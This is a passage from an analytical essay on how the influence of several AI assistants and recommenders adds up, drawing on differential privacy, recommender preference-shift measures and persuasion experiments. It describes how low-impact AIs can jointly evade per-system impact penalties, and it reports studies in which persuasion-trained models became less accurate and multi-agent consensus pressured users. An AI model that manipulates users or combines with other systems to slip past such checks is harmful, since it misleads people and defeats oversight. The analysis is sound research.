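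- A *solo limit* compares a world with only system i to a world with no system: |x({i}) − x(∅)| ≤ δᵢ. A trial tests this if its volunteers use one assistant and nothing else.
- A *removal limit* compares the present world to the same world minus system i: |x(N) − x(N without i)| ≤ δᵢ. A firm tests this when it withholds its product from randomly chosen users, who keep using everything else.
- A *worst-case limit* requires that adding system i shift the user by at most δᵢ whatever the others do: |x(S with i) − x(S)| ≤ δᵢ for every set S of other systems and every way in which they might behave.

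Only the worst-case limit guarantees that the joint shift is at most δ₁ + … + δₙ. To prove that it does, start with no systems and add them one at a time:

x(N) − x(∅) = [x({1}) − x(∅)] + [x({1, 2}) − x({1})] + … + [x(N) − x({1, …, n − 1})].

Each bracket is the effect of adding one system to some set of others, so the size of system i's bracket is at most δᵢ under its worst-case limit. The joint shift is at most the sum of these sizes.

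A solo limit bounds only the first bracket, and a removal limit bounds only the last. Two systems that satisfy both kinds of limit therefore have a joint influence of at most δ₁ + δ₂, because there are only two brackets. With three or more systems, neither limit bounds the brackets in between.

The proof holds the other systems' behaviour fixed in each comparison, but real learners retrain when a competitor appears. That is why the added shifts in the running example grew from 0.43 to 1.07 and 7.5. A worst-case limit allows for this retraining because it must cover any behaviour the others retrain to. When three learners have settled at a prediction of 10, each raises the outcome by 3, which together makes up the whole shift of 9, and none of them satisfies a worst-case limit below 3.

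A learner would have to keep its prediction between −1 and 1 to satisfy a worst-case limit of 0.3. Four such learners could raise the outcome by at most 1.2, whereas four unrestricted learners diverge. But the limit would make their predictions too low, with all four predicting 1 while outcomes averaged 2.2.

### Either is enough, or both are needed

Suppose two news feeds carry the same story, and reading it once moves a user's opinion by 10 points. If one feed dropped the story, the user would still read it in the other. Each feed therefore has zero influence under a removal limit, although together they have moved the user by 10 points.

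A different user distrusts any single assistant but is convinced when two recommend the same investment. Each assistant alone has no effect on this user, so each scores zero against a solo limit, but their joint shift is again 10.

Testing against both baselines would catch each of these cases, but it isn't enough in general. Suppose a user consults three assistants and is convinced whenever any two agree. One assistant alone changes nothing. Removing one of the three also changes nothing, because the remaining two still agree. Every assistant passes both tests with a score of zero, even though their joint shift is 10.

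| Case | Effect of one system alone | Effect of removing one | Largest effect of adding one | Joint shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems, either is enough | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Two systems, both are needed | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three systems, any two are enough | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The worst-case limit is safe in all three cases, but it can be much too strict. It allows for a joint shift of 20 in the two-system cases and 30 in the other, but the actual shift is 10. If ten feeds carried the same story, a regulator who wanted a joint shift of at most 10 might give each feed a limit of 1. No feed could then carry the story, although all ten together would have stayed within the joint limit.

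It is also hard to test. With three systems, there are 12 ways to compare a set of systems with and without one of its members. With ten systems there are 5,120, even if each system can only be on or off. For n systems, the proof uses only n of these comparisons, and the systems can be added in any order, so a regulator could test each newcomer on people who already use the incumbents. Those tests would cover every bracket, but only while the incumbents kept behaving as they did when tested.

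### The baselines in existing measures

Performative power, the measure that Hardt and colleagues propose, compares the present world to one in which a single firm acts differently. It therefore misses the same influence that a removal limit misses. If each of the two news feeds could only show the story or drop it, neither would have any performative power.

Researchers who work on *low-impact* AI study how to keep a powerful system from changing the world much beyond its task, and they have mostly considered a single system. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes that an AI maximize u − μR, where u rewards the task, R measures how much the world differs from one in which nobody switched the AI on, and μ sets the weight of that penalty.

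They then describe how two such AIs, Alice and Bob, could have a large joint effect. An asteroid is approaching, and a laser needs an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate to hit it. Alice supplies x and Bob supplies y. The design measures Alice's impact only in worlds where Bob is off, and Bob's only in worlds where Alice is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so each AI counts as low-impact. But both are actually on, so the laser deflects the asteroid.

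Armstrong and Levinstein offer this as a way to get useful work out of restricted systems, but it is the case in which both are needed, and the same method would work equally well for a harmful result. They warn that many low-impact AIs might have a large impact together, and their patch is to make each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. This may well stop AIs from coordinating, but it doesn't obviously stop their effects from combining by accident, since Alice and Bob also disregarded the worlds in which the other was active.

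A concrete measure for recommender systems comes from Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. In their model, a user's preferences give every item an engagement value. The measure takes the items that the user actually chose, and asks how much less engaging those items would have been if the user's preferences had developed in some "safe" way instead:

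shift = engagement under the user's actual preferences − engagement under the safe preferences.

The shift is large if the recommender has given people a taste for what it shows them. Carroll and colleagues use two versions of "safe". One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random. They treat the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender.

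The intended baseline is therefore a world without the system. The simulation has only one recommender, so the solo and removal baselines are the same. They would differ on real data, because the method learns how preferences change from the records of a platform's users, most of whom also use other platforms. Replacing this platform's choices with random ones would not remove the other platforms' influence, so the result would be closer to a removal limit. Two platforms that promote the same taste could then both appear nearly harmless, because each would be compared with a world in which the other still promotes it.

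In the simulation, users with certain preferences are more predictable, so a recommender has an incentive to move users toward those preferences. A recommender that maximized long-term engagement had an engagement score of 7.49. The same items would have scored −0.08 under users' initial preferences, so the shift, the difference between the two scores, was 7.57. When Carroll and colleagues added the two safe scores to the recommender's objective, engagement fell to 5.28 and the shift to −0.93, meaning that the items suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones.

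This works as a penalty for a single system, but a joint limit would need more. A penalty doesn't cap influence, because enough engagement can outweigh it. The measure can also be negative, so it isn't a distance, and the step-by-step proof doesn't apply to it. A joint limit also depends on the size of the estimated shift. When Carroll and colleagues replaced the true dynamics with a model learned from users' choices, the penalized recommender still ranked as safer, but the shift of 7.57 was estimated at only 4.30.

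### How data privacy got limits that add up

Data privacy researchers have studied a very similar problem. Organisations that publish records about people have often used *k-anonymity*, which means blurring details such as age and postcode until each person matches at least k − 1 others in the table. In *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) show how two such tables together can expose someone whom either table alone would protect.

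In their example, two hospitals in the same city publish their patients' conditions. Alice's employer knows her age and postcode, and that she recently visited both hospitals. Her details match four rows in one table, which list AIDS, heart disease and two viral infections. They match six rows in the other, which list AIDS, flu, two cases of tuberculosis and two of cancer. Only AIDS appears in both lists, so the employer learns her condition.

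To see how often this would happen, Ganta and colleagues used two census datasets and treated occupation as the secret. From each dataset they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, anonymized the samples independently, and looked for occupations that appeared in both of a person's groups. With k = 5, this revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the first dataset and about 60% in the second. It left at most four possible occupations for more than 60% of the shared people in the first dataset and about 95% in the second.

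Larger values of k exposed fewer people. When k was small, a third and fourth release exposed more people. Two stricter variants of k-anonymity also allowed considerable leaks. The experiment assumes that an attacker can always tell which group a person belongs to. For one anonymization method, a simple rule found the right group for only about 70% of people, so some real attacks would be less successful.

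k-anonymity fails here because it restricts what a reader can learn from one table alone, much as a solo limit restricts one system alone. *Differential privacy* restricts something else, namely how much one person's data can change what an organisation publishes. A randomized algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and any set T of possible outputs,

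Pr[A(D₁) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ T].

Suppose two hospitals publish independently randomized results, with limits ε₁ and ε₂. The probability of any pair of results is the product of the two separate probabilities. Changing Alice's data changes this product by at most a factor of e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the limits add up. If each limit is 0.1, changing Alice's data can make any pair of results at most 22% more likely.

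The hospitals don't need to know about each other, because the definition covers every possible database and assumes nothing about what else an attacker knows. Ganta and colleagues, following Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry, make this precise. Whatever an attacker believed beforehand, the probabilities they assign after seeing the output differ by at most e^ε − 1 from those they would have assigned if the hospital had left Alice's data out. The worst-case limit on influence gets its guarantee from a similar condition, that it must hold whatever the other systems do.

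Weaker definitions tend to fail the way solo limits do. *Singling out* is a term from European data protection law for isolating one person in a dataset. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019) defines a mathematical test for it and then constructs two releases that each pass. One is a random key computed from part of the data, and the other is somebody's record encrypted with that key. Neither helps an attacker alone, but anyone with both can read the record. The paper concludes that failing the test should disqualify a privacy technology, but passing it isn't enough for approval. The same seems true of solo and removal limits, because a high score reveals influence but a score of zero doesn't rule it out.

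When limits add up, a fixed total can be used up. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) describes an employer who asks a health insurer how many employees have made claims for some condition. The answer is 416 one day and 417 the next, after a new employee has joined, so the employer learns that the new employee has the condition. The insurer can prevent this by adding random noise, answering 420 and 415, for example. But an employer who could ask many times would average out the noise, so allowing more questions requires more noise in each answer. Engineers call the total privacy loss allowed a *privacy budget*, and a user's own device could keep track of it.

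People may take an answer from one assistant to another and back again. Differential privacy can handle the corresponding attack, in which someone alternates between several systems and chooses each question based on all the earlier answers. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (Lyu, 2022) proves that alternating gives the attacker no advantage if the systems run independently. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) points out that we can therefore assess each system separately and still have a guarantee for all of them.

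### Where the comparison breaks down

A hospital can prove its ε without knowing how anybody will behave, because it adds the noise itself. A worst-case limit on influence, however, depends on how people will react, including to combinations of systems that nobody has tried yet. A firm can cap what it controls, such as the number of messages it sends, but a message that has no effect alone may move a user by 10 points when another assistant agrees with it.

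What users do after receiving an answer also affects how much it influences them. Differential privacy is immune to post-processing, which means that nobody can increase the privacy loss by further analysing a published result without access to the data. Influence has no such protection, because a user may repost an assistant's answer and be moved further by their friends' replies than by the answer itself. A user may also notice an assistant's slant and discount everything it recommends, which reduces its influence. Each answer also changes the user before the next system interacts with them, whereas a database stays the same when people query it.

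There is also no agreed unit for influence. One platform might state its influence in opinion points and another in hours of viewing, and these can't be added together. In differential privacy, by contrast, an ε of 0.1 means the same for a hospital as for a census office. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) concludes that researchers still struggle to define low impact, let alone build systems that have it.

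Even for a single question, whether effects add up can depend on the unit used to measure them. Suppose each of two systems multiplies the odds that a user supports some policy by 1.5. If the user starts at a probability of 50%, the first system raises it to 60% and the second raises it to 69%, so the second effect looks weaker. If the user starts at 10%, the probability rises to 14.3% and then to 20%, so the second effect looks stronger. In percentage points, the effects partly overlap for one user and reinforce each other for the other, but in log odds each system always adds the same amount. This may be a reason to limit changes in odds rather than in percentages, as differential privacy does with its factor of e^ε, but doing so only helps if people really respond this way.

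### Small pushes that accumulate

In one respect influence is more forgiving than a loss of privacy, because people forget. Suppose that a fraction r of a user's displacement fades each week, while the systems together add Σδᵢ. If dₜ is the displacement after t weeks, then

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − r)dₜ + Σδᵢ.

The displacement stops growing when the weekly fading, r × d, equals the weekly push. This happens at

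d = Σδᵢ/r.

With r = 0.1, a system that pushes a user by 0.5 points a week eventually holds them 5 points from where they would otherwise be, and four such systems hold them 20 points away.

| | After 1 week | After 4 weeks | After 22 weeks | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Four systems | 2 | 6.9 | 18 | 20 |

A one-week trial of one system would measure a shift of 0.5 points, a fortieth of the 20 points that all four systems eventually cause. A trial long enough to measure that system's full 5-point effect would still miss three quarters of the total, and a one-week trial of all four systems would miss nine tenths.

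A weekly limit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing r. If r were 0.05, the long-run shifts would be 10 and 40 points. If the displacement never faded, a single system could add 26 points in a year.

The rate of fading may depend on how many systems there are. People probably forget a claim more slowly if several sources keep repeating it. If four systems halved r by doing this, they would eventually move the user by 40 points instead of 20, though none of them pushed any harder. Strictly, a worst-case limit should count slower forgetting as part of a system's effect. But a trial with new volunteers would not detect the slowing, because they don't yet have a displacement that could fade.

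### Pushes in the same direction and in opposite ones

The sum Σδᵢ is the total when every system pushes the same way with full force. Often they won't. Suppose that n systems give advice on many topics, and that each one's push averages zero across topics and has a typical size of δ (its standard deviation). Let r′ be the correlation between any two systems' pushes. The variance of the joint push contains n terms of δ², one for each system, and n(n − 1) terms of r′δ², one for each ordered pair. Its square root is the typical joint push:

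δ√(n(1 + (n − 1)r′)).

For five systems, the combined effect is 2.2δ at a correlation of 0, 4.1δ at 0.6, and 5δ at 1. A correlation of 0.6 therefore gives more than four fifths of the effect of five identical systems. For a hundred systems, the combined effect at the same correlations is 10δ, 78δ and 100δ. Adding systems substantially dilutes their influence only if the correlation is close to zero.

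Because r′ describes pairs of systems, testing a single system cannot reveal it. It has to be measured, but there are reasons to expect it to be positive. Assistants may learn from much of the same text, and if a model pushes users in some direction, the platforms that license it will all push them in that direction.

Under the same weekly limit, displacement also depends on how consistently each system pushes in one direction over time. If a system pushes by 0.5 points a week in a new random direction each time, the typical displacement with r = 0.1 is 0.5/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 1.1 points, compared with 5 if the direction never changes. For four such systems that are also uncorrelated with one another, it is about 2.3 points, compared with 20 if all four always push in the same direction.

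The correlation can also be negative. If one feed pushes a user up by 10 points and another pushes the same user down by 10, the joint shift is zero. A joint limit would permit both feeds, even though each exceeds a per-system limit of 5. Banning either one would then move the user by 10 points.

If the two feeds have different audiences, their effects don't cancel for any individual. Suppose that half the population uses each feed, and that opinions in both halves start with the same average and a standard deviation of 15. If the halves move 10 points in opposite directions, they end up 20 points apart. The population's average stays the same, but its standard deviation rises to 18. A limit on the average opinion wouldn't restrict this split. Performative power, as Hardt and colleagues define it, would partly capture the split because it averages the distance each person moves, so upward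 and downward moves don't cancel. But the average distance is 10 whether the population splits or everybody moves 10 points the same way.

If a limit keeps each person from moving more than D points, the average can't move by more than D, and the gap between any two people can't grow by more than 2D. The bound on the gap may be too loose to be very useful. For example, four systems that are each allowed to shift a user by up to 5 points in the long run could together shift each user by 20 points, and so widen the gap between two users by 40.

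Limits on an average across users add up if they are worst-case limits, but they allow the effects to be concentrated on a few people. Suppose each of four systems moves a tenth of the population by 10 points and doesn't affect anyone else. Each system's average effect is 1 point, so their joint average effect is at most 4 points. But if all four affect the same people, that tenth of the population moves by 40 points.

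## Evidence from people exposed to several sources

The effects of several systems can add up, overlap or cancel, and only experiments on people can show which happens in practice. This matters because many people use more than one AI assistant. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 44% said they used ChatGPT and 24% said they used Gemini, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that 49% of those surveyed used some chatbot. If that 49% includes everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini, at least 44 + 24 − 49 = 19% of adults use both, which is nearly two in five chatbot users.

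Pew asked about seven chatbots, whose shares add up to 116% of adults, so the average chatbot user has used about 2.4 of them. Use of several is most common among people under 50:

| Age | Use ChatGPT | Use Gemini | Sum of all seven shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 30% | 148% |
| 30–49 | 55% | 34% | 150% |
| 50–64 | 37% | 20% | 101% |
| 65 and over | 19% | 11% | 55% |

These figures include people who use a chatbot only occasionally. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) puts daily use at roughly one adult in four. The figures also don't show how often people take the same question to two assistants. Someone who uses ChatGPT for letters and Gemini for recipes gets only one assistant's advice on each.

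### What one conversation can do

The largest experiments on AI persuasion tested systems separately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring the message to the person and using a larger model mattered less. The successful methods worked by making the models supply more information, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

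In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders. In their first study, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

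Ordinary crowd workers moved people by 4.7 points relative to the control group, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash bonuses. The AI systems beat them by 4.6 points, which puts the AI effect at about 13 points. In a later study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

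The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI to about a debater's message length and writing speed, it lost 4.2 points and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A regulator could cap message length and speed, but a cap on each assistant wouldn't limit the total, because a user who consults two assistants can read twice as much.

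A second assistant might add less than the first, so it would be a mistake to estimate their combined effect by doubling the 13 points. In these conversations, AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed with the position relatively little, and 3.7 points among people who already agreed more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the second group may have had less room to move. The same could be true of people whom a first assistant had already moved.

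The researchers also told these systems which position to promote, but most people don't use an assistant that way. Participants gave their second rating right after the chat, so the 13-point shift was measured before any of it had faded.

### When the second voice agrees

In 1981, Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty found that three speakers who each gave a different argument persuaded students more than one speaker who gave all three. Three speakers who repeated a single argument didn't have the same advantage. Harkins and Petty suggested that listeners pay fresh attention when a new person starts to speak. This makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, because listeners who think harder also notice the flaws. Later experiments found that several sources prompted more thought only when people believed the sources were independent or had different perspectives.

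Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with AI in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*. They randomly assigned people to discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, and analysed the results for 93 participants. Everyone got the same prepared arguments, either from one agent or from several taking turns. The agents agreed with each participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

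Participants who talked to three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked to a single disagreeing agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. Three agents also shifted opinions more than a single agent did on one of the two topics, but the number of agents made no detectable difference on the other. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than a single agent.

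Participants seem to have responded to social pressure more than to the apparent weight of evidence. One person in the single-agent group reported feeling pressure to agree, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. Yet the groups gave similar ratings of how much the agents' information had influenced them. Song and colleagues suggest that people see AI agents as products of the same underlying system, so agreement among them seems like repetition. They also suggest that unanimous disagreement from five agents may have provoked resistance.

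This evidence is fairly weak. Song and colleagues ran eight main tests of whether the number of agents affected how far opinions moved or how extreme they became. Three were significant at the usual 5% level, but none would pass a Bonferroni correction, which divides that level by the number of tests. The five-agent group was also almost seven years younger on average than the other two, so comparisons with that group are harder to interpret.

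Rival assistants also differ from Song and colleagues' agents in ways that could weaken or strengthen their influence on users. The agents shared a chat window, and a host pointed out when they agreed, which made one participant feel like an outsider. Someone who consults two assistants in separate apps would probably feel less of this pressure. But two products from competing companies look more independent than three cartoon characters in one chat, so users may treat their agreement as stronger evidence. A second assistant would probably also bring new arguments, whereas this experiment held the arguments fixed.

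In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) kept the number of agents at three and varied how many disagreed with the participant. The 127 participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 before and after each of four rounds of discussion. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two were supportive. A third group started the same way, but the supportive agents switched sides in rounds three and four.

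On questions of fact, unanimous opposition produced the largest and fastest changes of opinion, and a single opponent produced the smallest and slowest. The differences were smaller on questions of value. When the supportive agents changed sides one by one, participants' confidence kept rising and ended higher than in the group with a single opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that a growing consensus can feel like accumulating evidence even if the information stays the same.

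These figures measure how far people moved in either direction. When Lee and Lee took the direction into account, the overall difference between unanimous and gradual opposition was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). Some participants thought the agents were coordinating and held their original view more firmly as a result. Lee and Lee's experiment had no single-agent group, so it didn't repeat Song and colleagues' comparison of one agent with three.

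In these experiments, a second source seems to add the most influence when it brings new arguments and looks independent of the first. The experiments don't establish a fixed amount of influence that each additional source adds.

### When the sources disagree

If opposed systems cancelled each other out, competition between them would limit their joint influence without any regulation. In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested this idea with competing *frames*, which present an issue in terms of one consideration. For example, limits on urban growth can be framed as a way to protect open space or as a cause of higher housing costs. Chong and Druckman presented students and other adults with frames about urban growth or an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They varied which side the frames supported, how strong the frames were and how often people encountered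 them.

Strong frames on opposite sides tended to offset each other, but competition changed the effects of framing without eliminating them. Overall, the effects depended more on the quality of a frame than on how often people encountered it, so an opposing source offers little protection if its arguments are weak.

In the 2026 persuasion experiments, each conversation had only one persuader, so they didn't test what happens when people hear both sides. If an AI argued for a policy, an elite debater argued against it, and their effects simply subtracted, the listener would still end up 4.6 points closer to the AI's side. People who hear both sides may respond quite differently. But if the effects do roughly subtract, two opposing assistants would cancel out only if they were about equally persuasive on the issue.

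*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compares chatbots that always disagreed with the participant, chatbots that reinforced the participant's view, and a balanced condition. Among the 83 participants, 59% of the opposing group (16 people) changed their opinion, compared with 31% of the balanced group (9 people) and 33% of the reinforcing group (9 people). The difference between the opposing and balanced groups was statistically significant.

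This would fit partial cancellation, but also other explanations. The percentages don't measure how far people moved. All three groups talked to chatbots, so it isn't clear how many people would have changed their minds without one. The opposing chatbots also had more room to change minds, since a chatbot that agrees with someone gives them little reason to switch sides.

Outside an experiment, people can also choose whom to listen to. Chong and Druckman's participants read the frames the researchers gave them, but a user with two opposed assistants may stop consulting the one they dislike, and then nothing offsets the other's influence.

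### Taking one platform away

These experiments all add a source, whereas Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) removed one in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. In a separate experiment for each platform, they paid a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their account for the six weeks before the US presidential election. The others received $25 to deactivate for one week, so the experiments measure the effect of about five additional weeks without the platform.

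Participants mostly complied. About 15–20% of the deactivation group still used the platform on a typical day, compared with about 90% before the experiment. Some participants let the researchers track their phones, which showed where part of the freed time went:

| | Without Facebook | Without Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's daily use of the platform | 43 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Extra time on the other of the two platforms | 2 minutes | almost none |
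| Extra time on other social apps | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Extra time on news apps | 1 minute | almost none |
| Share of the platform's usual time replaced | 26% | 57% |

People who gave up Instagram spent more than half of the freed time on other apps of the kinds the researchers tracked, including YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat. The rest went to other apps and to activities that the researchers did not observe.

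The political effects were mostly small. Deactivation had no significant effect on how much people disliked the other party, or on how far their policy views diverged from the other side's. For policy views, the 95% confidence interval ruled out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. The effects on voter turnout and on belief that the election was legitimate were also close to zero.

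Political participation fell by 0.17 standard deviations among people who went without Facebook and by 0.09 among those who went without Instagram, mainly because they did less political activity online, such as posting about politics and signing petitions. People who went without Facebook also knew less about recent news. They may have become better at recognising misinformation, but that result was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

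These are good estimates of what happens when one person gives up one platform. They test a removal limit, in the terms used for limits on influence. Allcott and colleagues point out that their estimates combine the effect of losing the platform with the effect of using whatever replaces it.

Substitution can make a platform's own influence look smaller than it is. Suppose that a minute on the replacement apps influences people exactly as much as a minute on the platform they left. If a share s of the time is replaced, the experiment measures only

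(1 − s) × the effect of the platform's time.

For Instagram, the measured effect would be 43% of the actual effect, so a measured effect of at most 0.04 standard deviations would be compatible with an actual effect of up to 0.04/0.43, or about 0.09. For Facebook, the limit would be 0.04/0.74, or about 0.05. Both are small, so this kind of substitution alone is unlikely to hide a large effect on policy views.

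However, this correction assumes that effects are proportional to time. It fails when people see the same political stories elsewhere, as with the two news feeds that carried one story. Allcott and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their results differ from those of an earlier experiment, in which giving up Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections reduced polarization on policy by 0.10 standard deviations. They suggest that giving up Facebook may have had less effect in 2020 because a presidential election surrounds people with political information from many other sources. They also mention that the two studies asked about different issues.

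Each of the two experiments removed only one platform. A group that gave up both would have helped to separate these possibilities, but its members would still have lived among friends, journalists and politicians who used both. Allcott and colleagues warn that deactivating many users at once, or for longer, could have broader effects on how people get information and what the media cover. Their participants were also unusual. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users whom Meta invited, only about one in 530 ended up in the main sample, although the researchers weighted the results to better represent the platform's users.

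AI assistants may not show the same pattern. A person who gives up one social app may not open another, but someone who still needs a letter written or a question answered will probably ask a different assistant. If so, removing one assistant at a time would reveal even less about their combined effect.

### Do different assistants push the same way?

How much several assistants can influence people also depends on how correlated their influences are. Researchers have mostly measured whether the models give similar answers, which is easier than measuring that correlation.

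*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar responses to open-ended requests, and that this threatens human creativity in the long run. In its best-known example, it reports that the models' responses to a request for a metaphor about time fall into two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. They did not find two clusters when they looked at what each response compared time to, or when they analysed the responses in several other ways. They also object to the original paper's baseline, the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts, because two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a cake recipe, whichever models wrote them. They find that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remains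 under a stricter comparison. They also show that changing the prompt reliably makes responses more varied, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

The evidence on errors is clearer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers independently and at random would agree a third of the time. The paper finds that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so between models that are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture.

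Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest. Whatever the cause, someone who checks one assistant's mistake against another may get the same mistake back and become more confident in it. The result for accurate models is a particular problem because people who want a reliable second opinion will tend to choose two accurate models.

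Similarity between two assistants' answers differs from similarity in their influence on users. Two assistants could give identical advice while users trust only one of them. They could also recommend the same candidate using completely different arguments. Agreement on exam questions is weak evidence about influence on political opinions or spending habits, and a rate of shared errors should not be used as the correlation between pushes in the formula for joint influence.

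The large persuasion experiments can't supply that correlation either, because the researchers decided which side each system would argue for. *DeliberationBench* (2026) has a more suitable design. It randomly assigns each participant one of several models for a conversation of two to ten messages about a policy proposal. It then compares the changes in participants' attitudes with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which people discussed the proposals with one another, and examines whether the results differ between models. With enough participants, researchers could calculate how far each model moved people on each proposal and see whether the same proposals gained or lost support with every model. That would come much closer to measuring whether the models shift attitudes in the same direction, though each participant would still have used only one model.

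### A trial with several assistants

No published trial seems to have randomly varied people's access to several real assistants and followed those people over time. The studies by Song and colleagues and by Lee and Lee come closest, but their agents were characters in a single short session.

Such a trial would need at least four groups. For several months, one would use neither of two assistants, one only the first, one only the second, and one both. If x is the average opinion in each group, the researchers would calculate

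x(both) − x(first only) − x(second only) + x(neither).

The interaction between the two assistants' effects is zero if the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. If both assistants push opinions upwards, the interaction is negative when their effects overlap and positive when they reinforce each other. It also includes any effect that appears only when someone uses both.

The main obstacle is probably the number of people needed. This calculation combines four noisy averages, while a test of one assistant combines two. If the overlap is half as large as one assistant's effect, detecting it equally reliably takes eight times as many people in each group. If the trial of one assistant had 500 people per group, this one would need 4,000 per group, or 16,000 across the four groups. The Facebook experiment was larger, with 19,857 people. But adding a third assistant would double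 the number of groups to eight. Participants would also have to avoid every assistant not assigned to them, including those built into their phones and search engines.

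## Dividing a joint limit among separate systems

A trial with several assistants would at best show how much they jointly influence users. To enforce a joint limit, a regulator also needs a rule for each firm. A firm should be able to comply by changing its own system, and the joint limit should hold if every firm complies.

### Row limits and column limits

The reflexivity matrix Γ gives a rule for dividing a joint stability limit among the learners. Column j lists learner j's effects on every learner's best response, including its own. The spectral radius of Γ never exceeds the largest column sum, so the group settles if every learner keeps its column sum below 1.

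The total error is the sum of all the learners' distances from equilibrium. In one round, an error of size d in learner j's model adds at most d times learner j's column sum to the new total. If every column sum is at most 0.9, the total error falls by at least 10% per round.

In the running example, three learners have column sums of 0.9. A fourth learner adds an entry to every column and raises every sum to 1.2, although none of the first three has changed. A regulator therefore can't certify a column sum permanently. With n identical learners, each coefficient must be below 1/n to keep the sums below 1, so the first three learners would have to reduce theirs from 0.3 to less than 0.25 when the fourth joins.

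The spectral radius never exceeds the largest *row* sum either, and row i lists the effects on learner i. Whether the limit applies to rows or columns determines which learner has to change. In the earlier example of two mapping firms, the large firm's column and the small firm's row both sum to 2.2, because both include the large firm's effect of 2 on the small one. A column limit would require the large firm to cut that effect to less than 0.8, while a row limit would require the small firm to react less to its data. Neither change is needed, because the pair's spectral radius is 0.65.

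Weights make the rule less wasteful. Mahrous and Di Pietro use a weighted row test in their convergence proof, and the same idea works for columns. Give each learner i a positive weight pᵢ, and require each learner j to satisfy

p₁Γ₁ⱼ + … + pₙΓₙⱼ < pⱼ.

A learner with a larger weight is allowed to affect the others more, but they are allowed to affect it less. If the large mapping firm has a weight of 4.5 and the small one a weight of 1, the large firm's weighted sum is 2.9, below its limit of 4.5, and the small firm's is 0.65, below its limit of 1. Any weight between 2.5 and 8 for the large firm would keep both sums below their limits. With a weight of 4.5 for the large firm, the small firm could raise its effect on the large one from 0.1 to almost 0.18, but with a weight of 7 it could raise it only to 0.11. The choice of weight therefore partly determines how much each firm can increase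 its effect on the other.

In the running example, the weights become shares of a budget. If learner j's prediction has its own coefficient cⱼ and the weights pⱼ add up to 1, the rule is cⱼ < pⱼ. One large learner could have a limit of 0.55 and three small ones limits of 0.15 each.

This budget guarantees only stability. If the coefficients add up to C, the outcome settles C/(1 − C) above its undisturbed value. To keep that shift to at most 1, C must not exceed 0.5, so four equal learners would get 0.125 each, half of what stability alone would allow.

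### A penalty for leaving a reference model

A learner can meet a row limit by changing its own training. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest adding a quadratic penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. In the running example, each learner would minimize the average of

(outcome − θ)² + λ(θ − r)²,

where r is the reference prediction. The penalty multiplies the curvature by 1 + λ, so the row sums of four learners fall from 1.2 to 1.2/(1 + λ). Retraining converges if λ is above 0.2.

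The penalty also changes the equilibrium. If r equals 1, the undisturbed value, the four learners settle at θ = (1 + λ)/(λ − 0.2).

| λ | Error factor per round | Resting prediction | Average outcome | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 13 | 16.6 | 3.6 too low |
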